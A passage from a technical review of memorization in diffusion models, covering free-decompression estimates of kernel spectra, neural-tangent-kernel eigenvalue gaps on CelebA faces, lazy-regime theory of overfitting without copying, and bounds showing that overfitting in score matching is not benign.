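2. Find the coefficients that bring P(z, q) as close to zero as possible at those points. Constraints keep the total share of eigenvalues at one and, optionally, match their mean and higher moments.
3. At each z, pick the right root. A polynomial of degree 7 in q has seven roots, and only one is the Stieltjes transform. The program identifies it at a point where the choice is clear, such as far from the spectrum, where q is close to −1/z, and follows it continuously from there.
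4. Raise κ from 1 to its final value in small steps, moving the pair (ζ, y) along the curve P(ζ, y) = 0 and correcting it after each step.
5. Read the density of eigenvalues from the imaginary part of q just above the real axis, and extrapolate to the axis itself. Without the extrapolation, a faint blur fills the gaps between groups.

The program can find the edges without computing the density. As ζ moves along the real axis past the end of a group, the matching z turns back, and the turning point is the edge. This gives an algebraic condition on P that the program solves directly for each κ.

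Rao and Edelman, who introduced the polynomial method in 2008, listed both the fitting and the choice of root as open problems. The degree of the polynomial also matters. In a test with a known answer, the spectrum had one group of eigenvalues in the block and three in the full matrix. Polynomials of too low a degree missed the three groups. One of them had reproduced the total share of eigenvalues in the block to within 0.01%, so a good fit to the block did not guarantee a good prediction for the full matrix. Degrees somewhat higher than necessary did little harm.

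### When the extrapolation is valid

Nica and Speicher's theorem requires the matrix and the choice of block to be asymptotically free. Roughly, the eigenvectors must have no special relation to the rows and columns that the block keeps. The matrix meets this requirement if a random rotation would leave its probability distribution unchanged.

The method can fail if the matrix is not randomly rotated. For example, a diagonal matrix with half its diagonal entries equal to 0 and the other half equal to 2 has eigenvalues with variance 1. A random block contains the same mixture whatever its size, so its spectrum already matches that of the full matrix. But the rule multiplies the block's variance by κ, so starting from a block one sixteenth the size, it would predict a variance of 16. In a randomly rotated matrix, multiplying by κ is correct because the spread of the eigenvalues comes from the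 off-diagonal entries, and each row of the block contains only 1/κ of them.

In 2025, Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues wrote that free decompression applies to "virtually any class of matrices", arguing that choosing rows and columns at random is enough to make the theorem hold. They corrected this in *Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression* (2026), where they trace the claim to a misreading of an earlier theorem and show that the method fails for covariance matrices in general, for instance when some variables vary more than others. For those matrices they propose a different rule, deformed decompression. They prove that both rules can be correct at once only for the Marchenko–Pastur family.

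As far as Gaussian equivalence holds, this correction does not rule out U, even though U is an average of products of activations and so resembles a covariance matrix. The features of a random-features network are statistically identical. In the Gaussian equivalent of U, all the randomness across features comes from the Gaussian matrices W and Ω, and rotating both leaves their distribution unchanged, so U meets the sufficient condition.

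### The 64,000-feature experiment

The team tested the method on a random-features diffusion model with 64,000 features and a hyperbolic tangent activation, at t = 0.01. The training set was 800 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which gives ψ_n = 8 and ψ_p = 640. They approximated the average over the noise with 1,024 draws and formed the whole matrix to check the result. They applied free decompression only to the pooled eigenvalues of blocks of 4,000 features. They fitted a polynomial of degree 7 in q and 5 in z, then extrapolated 16-fold to the full 64,000 features.

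| Features | Processor time, all eigenvalues | Processor time, free decompression | Largest edge error | Share in leftmost group, measured | Share in leftmost group, atom rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 32 s | (starting block) | 0.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 8,000 | 7 min | 35 s | 0.5% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| 16,000 | 59 min | 35 s | 0.2% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 32,000 | 7.5 h | 37 s | 0.8% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
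| 64,000 | 53 h | 39 s | 1.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

A single polynomial followed all the groups over several orders of magnitude. The edge errors exclude the far left end of the leftmost group. They are measured on a logarithmic axis, so the relative error in an eigenvalue, and in a training time calculated from it, can be larger than the percentage shown. The error of the whole distribution grew as the extrapolation went further, from 0.2% of the plotted logarithmic range at 8,000 features to 2.2% at 64,000.

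In the same 39 seconds, a standard method that multiplies the full matrix by random vectors had an error of 5.8%. When given three times as long, it had an error of 2.7% and did slightly better than free decompression on a second measure of distance. The larger advantage of free decompression is that it does not need access to the full matrix.

The theory describes the leftmost group as an atom. This group is so narrow that its density is ten billion times that of the rightmost group. The team fitted it as an ordinary continuous group, but it still behaved like an atom. Its centre stayed at about 0.0018, close to the theoretical value of s_t², and its share of the eigenvalues followed the atom rule to within about 1%.

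Most of the remaining error comes from 100 eigenvalues wrongly counted as part of the atom. In a block of 4,000 features, the atom should hold 4,000 − 100 − 800 = 3,100 eigenvalues (77.5%), but the measured group held 3,200 (80%). The extra 100 belong to a neighbouring group that had not yet separated. It had separated by 8,000 features, as the fitted polynomial also predicted. Starting the atom rule from 77.5% instead of 80% gives 88.8%, 94.4%, 97.2% and 98.6%, which match the measured shares exactly.

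The neighbouring group of 100 eigenvalues affects the memorization time. The theory assigns 800 eigenvalues to the small group, and the count matches only if these 100 are included, which makes their lower edge the smallest eigenvalue above the atom. The simple formula for λ_min assumes far more examples than dimensions and does not account for a separate group like this, so the edge has to be calculated another way. Free decompression located it with errors between 0.1% and 0.7%.

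The method failed at the left edge of the leftmost group of eigenvalues. It predicts that this edge falls to zero, but the smallest eigenvalue of the real matrix stays positive, shrinking at first roughly like p^(−2/3) and then about exponentially. The team derived the power law with an informal argument about finite matrices and has no correction for the exponential part. In the theory, all the eigenvalues in this group equal s_t² exactly, but only when p grows in proportion to d. Here p is more than six times d² = 10,000, which may be why they spread out. The failure would distort an estimate of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, but it should matter little for τ_mem, because this group does not affect the loss.

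### What a trained image model would require

The matrix in this experiment comes from a network with frozen random weights and Gaussian data, not from a trained image model. The team did not train the network, so the experiment tests the estimate of the spectrum but not the training times that follow from it.

The tests closest to practice used real images. One estimated the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, for a small, untrained two-layer network with 32,768 randomly initialized weights and inputs from CIFAR-10. Starting from 4,096 weights, free decompression estimated the share of negative eigenvalues to within 1.3 percentage points, but its error in the standard deviation reached 13% at full size. In the other test, Ameli and colleagues applied deformed decompression to the matrix of similarities between 8,000 photographs. Starting from 1,000 photographs,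 the method had an error of 3.7% of the logarithmic range.

For a trained U-Net, the matrix would have a row for every weight. The CelebA network with W = 32 has 4 million weights, so its matrix would take up about 128 terabytes, and a block of 4,000 weights would require a 1,000-fold extrapolation instead of a 16-fold one. The matrix would also change as the layers learn, whereas U stays fixed because the first layer is frozen, so an engineer would need blocks from several points in training.

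It is also unclear whether to use free or deformed decompression. The weights of a U-Net belong to layers of different kinds and sizes, so they are not interchangeable as random features are, and choosing weights at random does not make the matrix asymptotically free. Ameli and colleagues know of no way to tell which method applies without analytical knowledge of the matrix. For some matrices neither works, and free decompression cannot yet handle heavy-tailed spectra, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. A partial safeguard is to extrapolate from 1,000 weights to 8,000 and compare the result with the spectrum computed directly at 8,000. Agreement would support a longer extrapolation but not guarantee that it is accurate.

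Free decompression estimates eigenvalues but not eigenvectors, so even an accurate spectrum would not be enough to predict when memorization starts or ends. For random features, the theory gives the eigenvectors. For a U-Net, someone would have to measure which groups of eigenvalues affect the loss before treating a spectral edge as the start or end of memorization.

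## Do networks closer to practice show the same spectrum?

The matrix U describes a network whose first layer never changes. Every layer of a U-Net learns, so its features shift during training and no fixed matrix of feature products can describe it. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin and colleagues use the Gram matrix of the neural tangent kernel, which exists for any network. They calculate its spectrum for infinitely wide networks and measure it on CelebA faces, including in a U-Net during training. In each case they find a gap between the eigenvalues for directions the network learns early and those for directions it learns late. But on faces the gap comes after a different number of eigenvalues than the theory predicts.

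### The neural tangent kernel

Training corrects a network's output at one noisy point y by changing the weights. The output at another point x depends on the same weights, so it changes too. The neural tangent kernel measures by how much:

K(x, y) = ∇_θ s(x) · ∇_θ s(y),

where θ is the list of all the weights and s is one coordinate of the learned score. When K(x, y) is zero, correcting the output at y leaves the output at x alone.

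Urfin's team gives each of the n training examples m noise draws and keeps those draws fixed, so the network trains on N = nm noisy points. The Gram matrix G is the N × N table of K for every pair of these points. Let f be the list of the network's outputs at them. The target at each point is −ξ/√Δ_t, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

df/dτ = −(d/nm) G (f + ξ/√Δ_t).

The term in brackets is the remaining error. Along an eigenvector, or mode, of G with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as exp(−dλτ/nm), so the network learns that mode in a time of about nm/(dλ). As with U, the network learns the modes with the largest eigenvalues first. If training stops at time τ, the network has learned the modes whose eigenvalues exceed about nm/(dτ).

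This equation holds at any width, but K usually changes as the weights move. In the lazy regime, where the network is infinitely wide and each weight barely moves, K keeps its initial value and the equation has an exact solution. A random-features network has a fixed K at any width, equal to the average product of its feature activations at x and y. For the same network and the same noise draws, G and U have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a factor of nm/p, because one is a matrix times its transpose and the other is the transpose times the matrix.

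In a wide two-layer network that trains both layers, K is the sum of one term per layer, and the second layer's term is the random-features kernel. With the ReLU function, adding the first layer's term doubles the weight of the kernel's linear part, from 0.25 to 0.5. At low noise, it also nearly quadruples the weight of the nonlinear remainder, from 0.09 to 0.34. The ratio between the two weights, which helps determine how much later memorization comes, therefore falls from 2.7 to 1.5. So training the first layer narrows the window for early stopping, at least while the network's parameters barely move.

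### How noise copies create a second group

The theory covers kernels that depend only on the inner product of the two points, K(x, y) = h(x·y/d). For standard Gaussian data in high dimension, x·y/d takes almost only three values. It is 1 for a noisy point with itself, e^(−2t) for two noisy copies of the same example, and close to 0 for copies of different examples. Expanding h around these values gives, apart from a single outlying eigenvalue that plays no role,

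G ≈ μ₁² YᵀY/d + v_t² B + s_t² I.

The columns of Y are the N noisy points, and B has a 1 for every pair of copies of the same example and a 0 elsewhere. For random features, the three weights are μ₁², v_t² and s_t², as in U. Other kernels have different weights, such as h′(0) in place of μ₁².

When n is much larger than d, this matrix has four groups of eigenvalues. The numbers in the table are for the random-features kernel with the hyperbolic tangent, m = 4 copies, n = 8d and t = 0.1, to leading order.

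| Group | Number of eigenvalues | Eigenvalue | Example | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | d | μ₁² nm/d | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Inert | n − d | s_t² + m v_t² | 0.069 | no effect on the score |
| Memorization | d | s_t² + (m − 1) v_t² Δ_t | 0.021 | 1,500 |
| Inert | nm − n − d | s_t² | 0.014 | no effect on the score |

The memorization group comes from how the m noisy copies of each example deviate from their average. The values of one data coordinate at all N noisy points form a list that can be split into the average over each example's copies and each copy's deviation from that average. The deviations are pure noise and make up a share (m − 1)Δ_t/m of the list's squared length.

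The two parts, the averages and the deviations, span a plane. The linear term μ₁² YᵀY/d acts along the list and produces the large eigenvalue. The perpendicular direction in the plane combines the averages and deviations with opposite signs. The linear term does not act on this direction, but B does. B multiplies the averages by m and the deviations by zero, and the averages make up a share (m − 1)Δ_t/m of this direction. Its eigenvalue is therefore (m − 1) v_t² Δ_t, plus s_t² from the identity. When m = 1 there are no deviations, so the plane shrinks to a line and the memorization group does not exist.

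A mode in this group responds to how the noise differs between noisy copies of one example. To fit it, the network has to map all the copies back to the same clean point, which means learning the steep, example-specific part of the empirical score.

The generalization eigenvalues are of order nm/d, and the memorization eigenvalues are of order m, independent of n. The network learns a mode with eigenvalue λ in time nm/(dλ), so it learns the generalization modes at a time that does not depend on n and the memorization modes at a time proportional to n/d. When the data vary more in some directions than in others, each direction has its own pair of eigenvalues. A direction with more variance has a larger generalization eigenvalue and a smaller memorization eigenvalue, so the network learns the common structure in that direction sooner and the example-specific noise later.

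### More examples than powers of the dimension

When n lies between d^k and d^(k+1) for some whole number k, a wide network can learn polynomial approximations of the score up to degree k, and the generalization group splits by degree. For each degree j up to k, there are about d^j/j! eigenvalues of order nm/d^j, which the network learns at a time of order d^(j−1). The memorization group does not split. It has about d^k/k! eigenvalues of order m, which the network still learns at a time of order n/d.

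The margin between the last useful modes and the memorization modes is therefore n/d^k, which can be much smaller than n/d. Urfin's team illustrates the case k = 2 with d = 64 and n = 2d² = 8,192. The 64 linear modes are learned at a time of order 1, about 2,000 quadratic modes at a time of order 64, and memorization happens at a time of order 128. Apart from constants, only a factor of two separates learning the quadratic part of the score from overfitting. The spectrum in their simulation agreed with the prediction. The derivation assumes that the kernel's own modes are polynomials of the data, which is true for data spread evenly over a sphere and approximately true for standard Gaussian data in high dimension.

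### An error that more data does not remove

Urfin's team also worked out how learning the memorization modes affects the score at new points. They split the test error into the variance of the learned score between training sets and the bias, which is the distance between the true score and the learned score averaged over training sets. For standard Gaussian data, the average learned score is −bx for some number b, and the squared bias is (b − 1)², which is zero when b = 1.

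With m = 1, b approaches 1 as the training set grows, so the bias vanishes as in ordinary regression. With several copies per example and training run to completion, b stays far from 1 however large n is. For the hyperbolic tangent kernel at t = 0.01, the formulas give b ≈ 23 with four copies, and b approaches 1/Δ_t ≈ 50 as the number of copies grows. A larger training set reduces only the variance. The bias remains because the network learns to subtract nearly the whole noisy point whichever training set it sees, so averaging over training sets cannot cancel the error.

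Stopping early avoids this. The team did the calculation for a penalty on large weights instead, since a penalty of strength 1/τ (in suitable units) acts much like stopping at time τ. With the best penalty and low noise, the squared bias and the variance add up to

1/(1 + mnΔ_t/d).

With n = 1,000d, m = 4 and t = 0.01, this is about 0.013, while the squared bias of the fully trained network is about 490. The bias begins to rise once the penalty has weakened to no more than the memorization eigenvalues. Simulations with d = 256 agreed with the formulas, and gradient descent gave nearly the same curves as the penalty.

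This calculation gives the bias of the score, which differs from the bias of the samples. If a model copies its training set perfectly, its samples follow the true distribution when pooled over many possible training sets. The generated distribution therefore has no bias, but it depends entirely on which examples the model trained on. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, who study the same kind of kernel, treat the score and the samples separately.

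### Cutting off the kernel on CelebA faces

For real images, the team used a convolutional network whose K has a known formula at infinite width, so they replaced training with a linear regression on the Gram matrix. The images were again small grayscale CelebA faces. The team mixed each face x with noise ξ as (1 − s)x + sξ and predicted ξ − x, which is equivalent to learning the score after a change of scale. They examined the spectrum at s = 0.05, which corresponds to a diffusion time t of about 0.0014.

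With m = 4 noisy copies of each face, the eigenvalues fell into two groups with a gap near rank n. The large eigenvalues grew in proportion to n, and the small ones did not depend on n. When n was fixed at 256 and m varied from 1 to 64, the second group appeared only for m above 1. The large eigenvalues grew in proportion to m, and the second group grew more slowly. The large eigenvalues therefore scale as the theory predicts, but the second group's growth with m differs somewhat from the prediction.

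Next, the team kept only the r largest modes in the regression, which is roughly the same as stopping training once the network has learned those modes. They generated images at each r for training sets of 256 to 3,072 faces, with m = 8. The FID fell to a good value at about the same r for every training set, and larger sets reached lower values, up to about 2,048 faces. Copies appeared at a rank proportional to the training-set size n, so the copying curves for different n coincided when plotted against r/n. With few faces, copies appeared before the FID reached its minimum, but as n grew, there was a widening range of ranks at which the model produced new faces and no copies. For large enough n, the test loss was lowest near r = n. In U-Nets, the training time at which copies appear is also proportional to n, both in the CelebA experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues and in the vision models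 of *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

A set of images generated from 3,072 training faces was blurry with 2,048 modes. With more modes, the images became sharp new faces that differed from the corresponding training faces in gender, hairstyle and accessories. These features then became more like those of the training faces, and with all 24,576 modes every image was a copy of a training face.

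The team counted copies in samples started from the noise vectors it had used in training. With fixed noise, the training points for one pair of face and noise vector lie on a straight line between the two, and the target is the same at every point on the line. A regression that fits all its targets exactly will therefore lead the sampler along this line from the noise vector to the face, even with m = 1, when the memorization group is absent. This set-up guarantees copying at full rank, so the copies do not show what the model would generate from fresh noise. It also makes the new faces at intermediate ranks more convincing, since the model produced them even when sampling started from a noise vector paired with a training face. The FID is unaffected because the team computed it from fresh noise.

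### A U-Net that learns its features

Unlike infinitely wide networks, U-Nets adapt their features, so the team recalculated a U-Net's Gram matrix K during training. The U-Net had the same design as in the earlier CelebA experiments, with width W = 32, and was trained on 256 faces with m = 8. The gradient of every output with respect to every weight would be too large to store, so they estimated K from 16 random combinations of the outputs.

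Before training, the spectrum had two groups of eigenvalues with a gap near rank 256, as in the infinitely wide network. The eigenvalues rose and fell during training, but the gap persisted and became sharper, while the share of copies rose from 0 to 86%. These measurements were at s = 0.23, or t ≈ 0.04. Because this network's kernel changes during training, its initial spectrum does not determine the training times as it does in the lazy regime. The persistent gap is evidence that fast and slow modes also separate outside lazy training, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one network trained on one small dataset.

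To test whether the small eigenvalues cause the copying, the team added a penalty on large weights to this U-Net. The penalty kept the network from copying for 10,000 steps, whereas about half its samples were copies without it. The team set the penalty's strength γ to the 256th eigenvalue of G, separately for each noise level, and updated it as the kernel changed. In the linear theory, the penalty multiplies the learned part of a mode with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + γ). This halves the mode at the gap, takes 9% off a mode with ten times that eigenvalue, and leaves only 9% of a mode with a tenth of it. With the penalty, the test loss stayed close to the best value; without it, the test loss rose sharply. The penalty also made the small eigenvalues spread out smoothly instead of forming a separate group.

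This is the most direct evidence that the slow modes are responsible for copying in a real network, but it does not show that the gap is the right place for the cut-off. Ordinary weight decay also stopped copying in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gu's team. Testing cut-offs above and below the 256th eigenvalue would show whether copying returns or learning suffers. The training set of 256 faces was also smaller than the roughly 300 that a CelebA U-Net needs to make good images before it starts copying. The penalized network had a good test loss for such a small training set, but that does not mean it generated good faces.

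Setting the penalty at every noise level also avoids having to settle a disagreement about where copying begins. Urfin's team places memorization at low noise, where the memorization eigenvalues shrink and the score's errors grow. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) instead traces the copying of whole samples to medium noise levels. Both can be right if the score's errors are largest at low noise but the training example to be copied is already determined by then. In that case, a spectrum at one low noise level would not be enough to predict when copies appear.

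### Why the eigenvalue counts differ

The three spectra agree that a gap separates early learning from late learning, but they put different numbers of eigenvalues on each side.

| | U, with p > n and n much larger than d | Gram matrix in theory, n much larger than d | Gram matrix on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise draws per example | infinitely many | m | 4 or 8 in most tests |
| Large eigenvalues | d | d | about n |
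| Small eigenvalues | n | d | the remaining n(m − 1) |
| Inert eigenvalues | p − n − d | nm − 2d | not separated |

The difference between the two theories, n small eigenvalues against d, mostly comes down to which eigenvalues affect the learned score. Converting the eigenvalues of G into those of U shows that n − d of the n small eigenvalues of U are about v_t² p/n, and the other d are about Δ_t times that size. When n is much larger than d, the n − d modes barely affect the learned score, and memorization comes from the d modes with smaller eigenvalues. For the 64,000-feature network on which Ameli's team tested free decompression, the conversion predicts 700 eigenvalues near 2 and 100 near 0.04, which would account for the separate group of 100 next to the atom. In a network much wider than its training set, memorization still comes at a time proportional to n, but at low noise it finishes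 much later than a typical small eigenvalue of U suggests.

An appendix to *First Learn, Then Memorize* describes U differently again, as having d large eigenvalues above a plateau of p − d equal ones. This description is correct only when there are far more examples than features. When there are more features than examples, the n fingerprints cannot spread evenly over p dimensions, and the plateau splits into the small group and the atom that Bonnaire and colleagues found.

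The mismatch between theory and faces is harder to resolve. With d = 1,024 pixels, the theory predicts 1,024 large eigenvalues for any training set much larger than that, but the gap on CelebA moved with n. Urfin's team attributes this to the structure of natural images. A few directions hold most of the variance in face images, and the variance along the others falls off gradually, so the images behave as if they had far fewer than 1,024 dimensions. The polynomial groups would then lie close together and could merge. If faces had an effective dimension of 20, there would be 20 linear modes, 210 quadratic ones and 1,540 cubic ones, together enough to fill every rank up to n for most of the training sets in these tests.

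This explanation is plausible, but a gap at rank n would probably appear for any kind of data at low noise. At s = 0.05, the eight noisy copies of a face are almost the same image, so their rows of G are almost identical. A matrix made of n distinct rows, each repeated m times, has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and small differences between the copies make the others small instead of zero. The theoretical Gram matrix has the same gap at low noise. Its first n eigenvalues are the d generalization modes and the n − d inert modes just below them, and the rest are much smaller.

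The position of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how many modes a network needs to generate good faces. The truncation experiment is more informative, because the FID reached a good value at a rank that did not depend on n, as expected if a fixed number of modes carried the structure all faces share. The theory also assumes many examples per dimension, but the CelebA training sets had at most three images per pixel, and the U-Net's had only one for every four pixels. Repeating the measurement on smaller pictures, with n far above d, would show whether the modes between rank d and rank n are inert, as for Gaussian data, or carry finer details of faces.

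## Does overfitting the training objective mean copying the data?

The eigenvalues of a kernel determine when a network begins to fit its individual training examples. Whether the network then generates copies also depends on the sampler, which uses the score only at points along its path. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues worked out both the timing of the fit and the effect of the sampler for very wide networks in the lazy regime. In their theory, a model can reach almost zero training loss and still produce no copies.

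### Bumps around the training examples

The theory covers the same kind of kernel as Urfin's team does, K(x, y) = h(x·y/d) with a smooth function h, but lets the number of examples n grow in proportion to the dimension d. As in the random-features theory, each noise level has its own model, trained on the exact average over all noise. The theory allows any data covariance but excludes data that lie near a low-dimensional surface. If the power series of h has enough terms, the kernel can approximate any function, including the empirical score, so limited capacity cannot prevent copying in this model.

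The curvature of h matters only for noisy copies of the same training example, because the overlap x·y/d of two unrelated points is close to zero, where h is almost linear. Let u = e^(−t) x_i + √Δ_t ξ be a noisy copy of example i. Along a unit vector v, the model should output −v·ξ, the negative of the noise. To leading order, the kernel can produce outputs of the form

w·u + b_i.

The vector w is the same for every example. The offset b_i is specific to example i and comes from what the team calls a localized bump, a part of the learned function that is large only around the noisy copies of that example. A random-features network has the same two parts, but its offsets come from fingerprints instead of bumps.

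This form fits the training objective perfectly when w = −v/√Δ_t and b_i = e^(−t) v·x_i/√Δ_t. Like the fully trained random-features network, the model then subtracts the whole noisy point and adds back the matching training example, but at a new point it has no example to add back.

### Three phases of training

The linear part w develops first, in a training time of order d. If training stops at the best time, which is also of order d, the model has learned a shrunken version of the sample covariance, as a well-regularized linear denoiser would. The offsets grow more slowly, in a time proportional to n. As the offsets come to account for the part of the fit that depends on x_i, the linear part drifts towards −v/√Δ_t, which holds no information about the data. For h(x) = x + x⁴/12, one of the kernels the team simulated, with 240 examples in 120 dimensions at t = 0.2, the formulas give a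 time of about 120 for the linear part and about 44,000 for the offsets. With a more strongly curved h, the offsets grow faster and the model overfits earlier.

At longer training times τ, up to a power of d that depends on the kernel, the training loss goes to zero at least as fast as d/τ. The learned score at a typical new point is then −x/Δ_t, the score of pure noise with variance Δ_t. A very wide random-features network trained to completion learns this score too. Further training sharpens the bumps but doesn't change the test loss.

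The model approaches the empirical score only after training for longer than any power of d, and the test loss then doubles. At a new point, the overfitted model's prediction of the clean image is zero, so its error is the image x itself. The memorizing model predicts the nearest training example. In high dimension this example is almost perpendicular to x and about as long, so the squared distance between them is about twice the squared length of x.

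The table shows the losses for data with unit variance, scaled so that predicting zero noise gives a loss of 1. The first row assumes many examples per dimension.

| Training time | Training loss | Guess of the clean image at a new point | Test loss, t = 0.01 | Test loss, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order d, best stopping time | Close to the test loss | Shrunken copy of the noisy point | 0.98 | 0.14 |
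| Higher powers of d | Near 0 | Zero | 50 | 0.16 |
| Longer than any power of d | Near 0 | Nearest training example | 99 | 0.31 |

At t = 1, overfitting costs almost nothing. Below t ≈ 0.35, the overfitted model does worse than one that always predicts zero noise.

The proof of the second row covers training times up to at least order d⁵, which is about 10¹⁵ for 1,024 dimensions, compared with 10³ for learning the covariance. The last row is less complete because it describes the limit of infinite training on a fixed dataset, and copying is known only to take longer than any power of d to start. For some kernels the test loss can diverge in this limit, so the theorem applies to guesses that have first been moved to the nearest point of a region containing the training data.

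Marion and Wu urge researchers to study what a model learns before it memorizes, instead of why it does not memorize. A lazy model at this scale learns the covariance of the data, then loses most of it through overfitting.

### Why the sampler misses the bumps

A run of the reverse process starts from Gaussian noise, which is nearly perpendicular to every training example. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that if the linear part of the score drives the run, its overlap with each of the n examples remains of order 1/√d throughout. The bumps act only where the overlap is of order one, so adding them to the score leaves the distribution over entire paths nearly unchanged.

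With 32,768 standard Gaussian examples in 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap between a random point and any of the examples is about 0.14. For an odd activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, the nonlinear part of the kernel shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the overlap. The bump around the closest example therefore has about 0.3% of its full strength at the random point.

This also explains the copies that George and colleagues counted in their random-features model. They started each run from a training example noised to t = 0.1, where the overlap with that example is about 0.9, so every run began inside a bump. Their test shows that an overfitted score can keep a sample near a training example, but not whether a run from pure noise would reach one. In the lazy theory, it does not.

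A linear score turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian samples, so the lazy model generates a Gaussian whatever the true distribution looks like. It loses all structure in the data beyond the training covariance. The covariance of the generated Gaussian depends on the training covariance, the ratio n/d, the kernel and the stopping times.

Latourelle-Vigeant's team thinks a form of benign overfitting may be possible here, because the bumps never affect the samples. But the linear part of the overfitted score does. If the score is −x/Δ_t at every noise level, the team's equation for the covariance of the samples gives a variance of Δ_t, which is 0.02 when the sampler stops at t = 0.01. Every sample is then the average of the data plus faint noise. Overfitting only at noise levels below t = 0.1 is nearly as damaging, since it leaves about 3% of the variance. The samples don't copy the training data,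 but they resemble it only if training stops before the linear part has lost the data's covariance.

A lower score error also doesn't always mean better samples. One calculation compared three ways of setting the training time at each noise level, using 800 examples in 720 dimensions, with a variance of 1.42 in 504 directions and 0.03 in the rest. One of the three had a larger score error than the setting that was optimal at every level, but its samples were slightly closer to the true distribution when the sampler stopped early.

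The proof that samples stay Gaussian covers training times up to d^(1+c), with c below 1/6. At 1,024 dimensions, that is at most about 3 times d, whereas the offsets in the simulated kernel need training times hundreds of times d. At realistic sizes, the proof therefore covers little more than the phase in which the model learns the covariance. The team regards the limit as an artifact of the proof and expects the result to hold as long as the training loss is vanishing.

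### Random features trained on photographs

Suppose someone trained a fully connected random-features model on 32,768 faces of 1,024 pixels and ran the whole reverse process. If the lazy theory applied, the outputs would be smooth random patterns with the average and pixel correlations of the training faces. However long a practical training run lasted, none would look like a particular person, and the share of copied faces, which Bonnaire and colleagues measured in U-Nets, would stay at zero. The only visible sign of overfitting would be a gap between the training and test losses.

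Real image models break the assumptions in both their data and their architecture. Faces vary mostly along a few directions, so two different faces overlap much more than two random points in 1,024 dimensions. With an effective dimension of 20, for example, typical overlaps would be around 0.2, and the largest among thousands of examples would be far higher, so a run could enter a bump. As for architecture, Urfin's team used the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on CelebA and obtained sharp new faces, which no Gaussian model could produce. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, along with networks that learn their features.

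### Why the overfitting is not benign

Overfitting can be benign in regression because narrow bumps in the learned function fit the label errors, while its smooth part fits the signal. In score matching, the bumps fit the clean example x_i, which is the signal, and the smooth part fits only the noise.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, show that no choice of network avoids this, because one function cannot be close to two scores that are far apart. They prove that the network's expected squared distance to the empirical score on noised training data, plus its expected squared distance to the true score on new data, is at least half the relative Fisher information between the two noised distributions. The relative Fisher information is the average squared difference between their scores, and it grows without limit as t goes to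 zero.

Their main theorem covers all noise levels together. For the usual weighting, a model can have both a small training loss and a small test loss only if

n ≥ (8√(dΔ_t))^(−D/2),

where t is the smallest noise level in training and D is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The same bound applies if the test loss is replaced by the distance between the generated and true distributions, so good samples are no easier to combine with overfitting than a good score. This agrees with the near-zero variance of the fully overfitted lazy model.

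The bound grows exponentially with D, but its constants are too loose to apply directly. For 1,024 pixels, it exceeds one example only when t is below about 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the smallest noise levels the paper lists for popular implementations, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, are both larger. The practical case therefore relies more on the paper's solvable example and experiment.

The solvable example is a random-features network without a nonlinearity. Like any linear denoiser, it treats variation in directions the training examples do not cover as noise, and it learns a score of −x/Δ_t there. A regression with the smallest possible weights would give those directions zero weight. Farghly's team describes the difference as a missing alignment between the target and the sample covariance. For unit-variance data with ten times as many dimensions as examples, at t = 0.1, their formula gives a squared score error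 of about 9 per coordinate when the network has five features per example. The error rises to about 18 when there are as many features as dimensions, and stays there as more features are added. By comparison, a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

The team trained U-Nets of increasing width on a subset of CIFAR-10 until the loss converged. The narrowest networks generated poor images, medium-width networks generated good new ones, and the widest nearly reproduced the training set. Test error followed a U shape as width increased, whereas in regression it falls again at large widths.

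Urfin and colleagues place the impossibility result from Farghly's team at one end of a range, where each example gets infinitely many noise draws. Long training runs approach this case. At the other end, each example gets a single draw, and overfitting is benign.

### Image generators that overfit without copying

Large image generators also show the separation between training and sampling. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Memorize in Training — and Generalize in Inference*, another version of *Beyond Sample Copying*, studied EDM2 models trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They added noise to training and validation images, had the network predict the clean images, and measured how far the predictions were from the originals. Their measure was a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from DINOv2, a newer image-recognition network, instead of Inception. The relative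 gap between the training and validation distances grew almost linearly with training time.

They then replaced the noised photographs with unfinished samples, taken from the sampler at the same noise level. The gap between the distances to the training set and to the validation set now levelled off as training continued, as it did for finished samples. Guesses from unfinished samples were also less similar to their nearest training image than guesses from noised training images. Kaiser and Kollmann conclude that the sampler's path runs outside the thin shells where the noised training images lie and where the network learned to favour its training images.

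They attribute the path to the network's own error, which they illustrate with points on a circle, assigned alternately to training and validation. They took the exact empirical guess and blurred the positions of the training points by an adjustable amount. With little blur, the guesses snapped to the training points and the gap was large at intermediate noise levels, as in EDM2. With more blur, the guesses moved smoothly towards the circle and the gap shrank. In the lazy theory, the paths instead miss the training examples because random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular.

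Part of the gap could come from differences between ImageNet's training and validation images. The DINOv2 distance between two random subsets of the training images is 13.5, while the distance between a training subset and the validation set is 20.6. That difference is constant throughout training, so it cannot make the gap grow. The sampling result may only describe generalization without explaining it, because any model that generates new images passes through noisy versions of new images on the way, and its paths would therefore stay away from the training examples. Starting the sampler from noised training images, as George's team did, and checking whether EDM2 returns to the originals would show how much the starting point matters.

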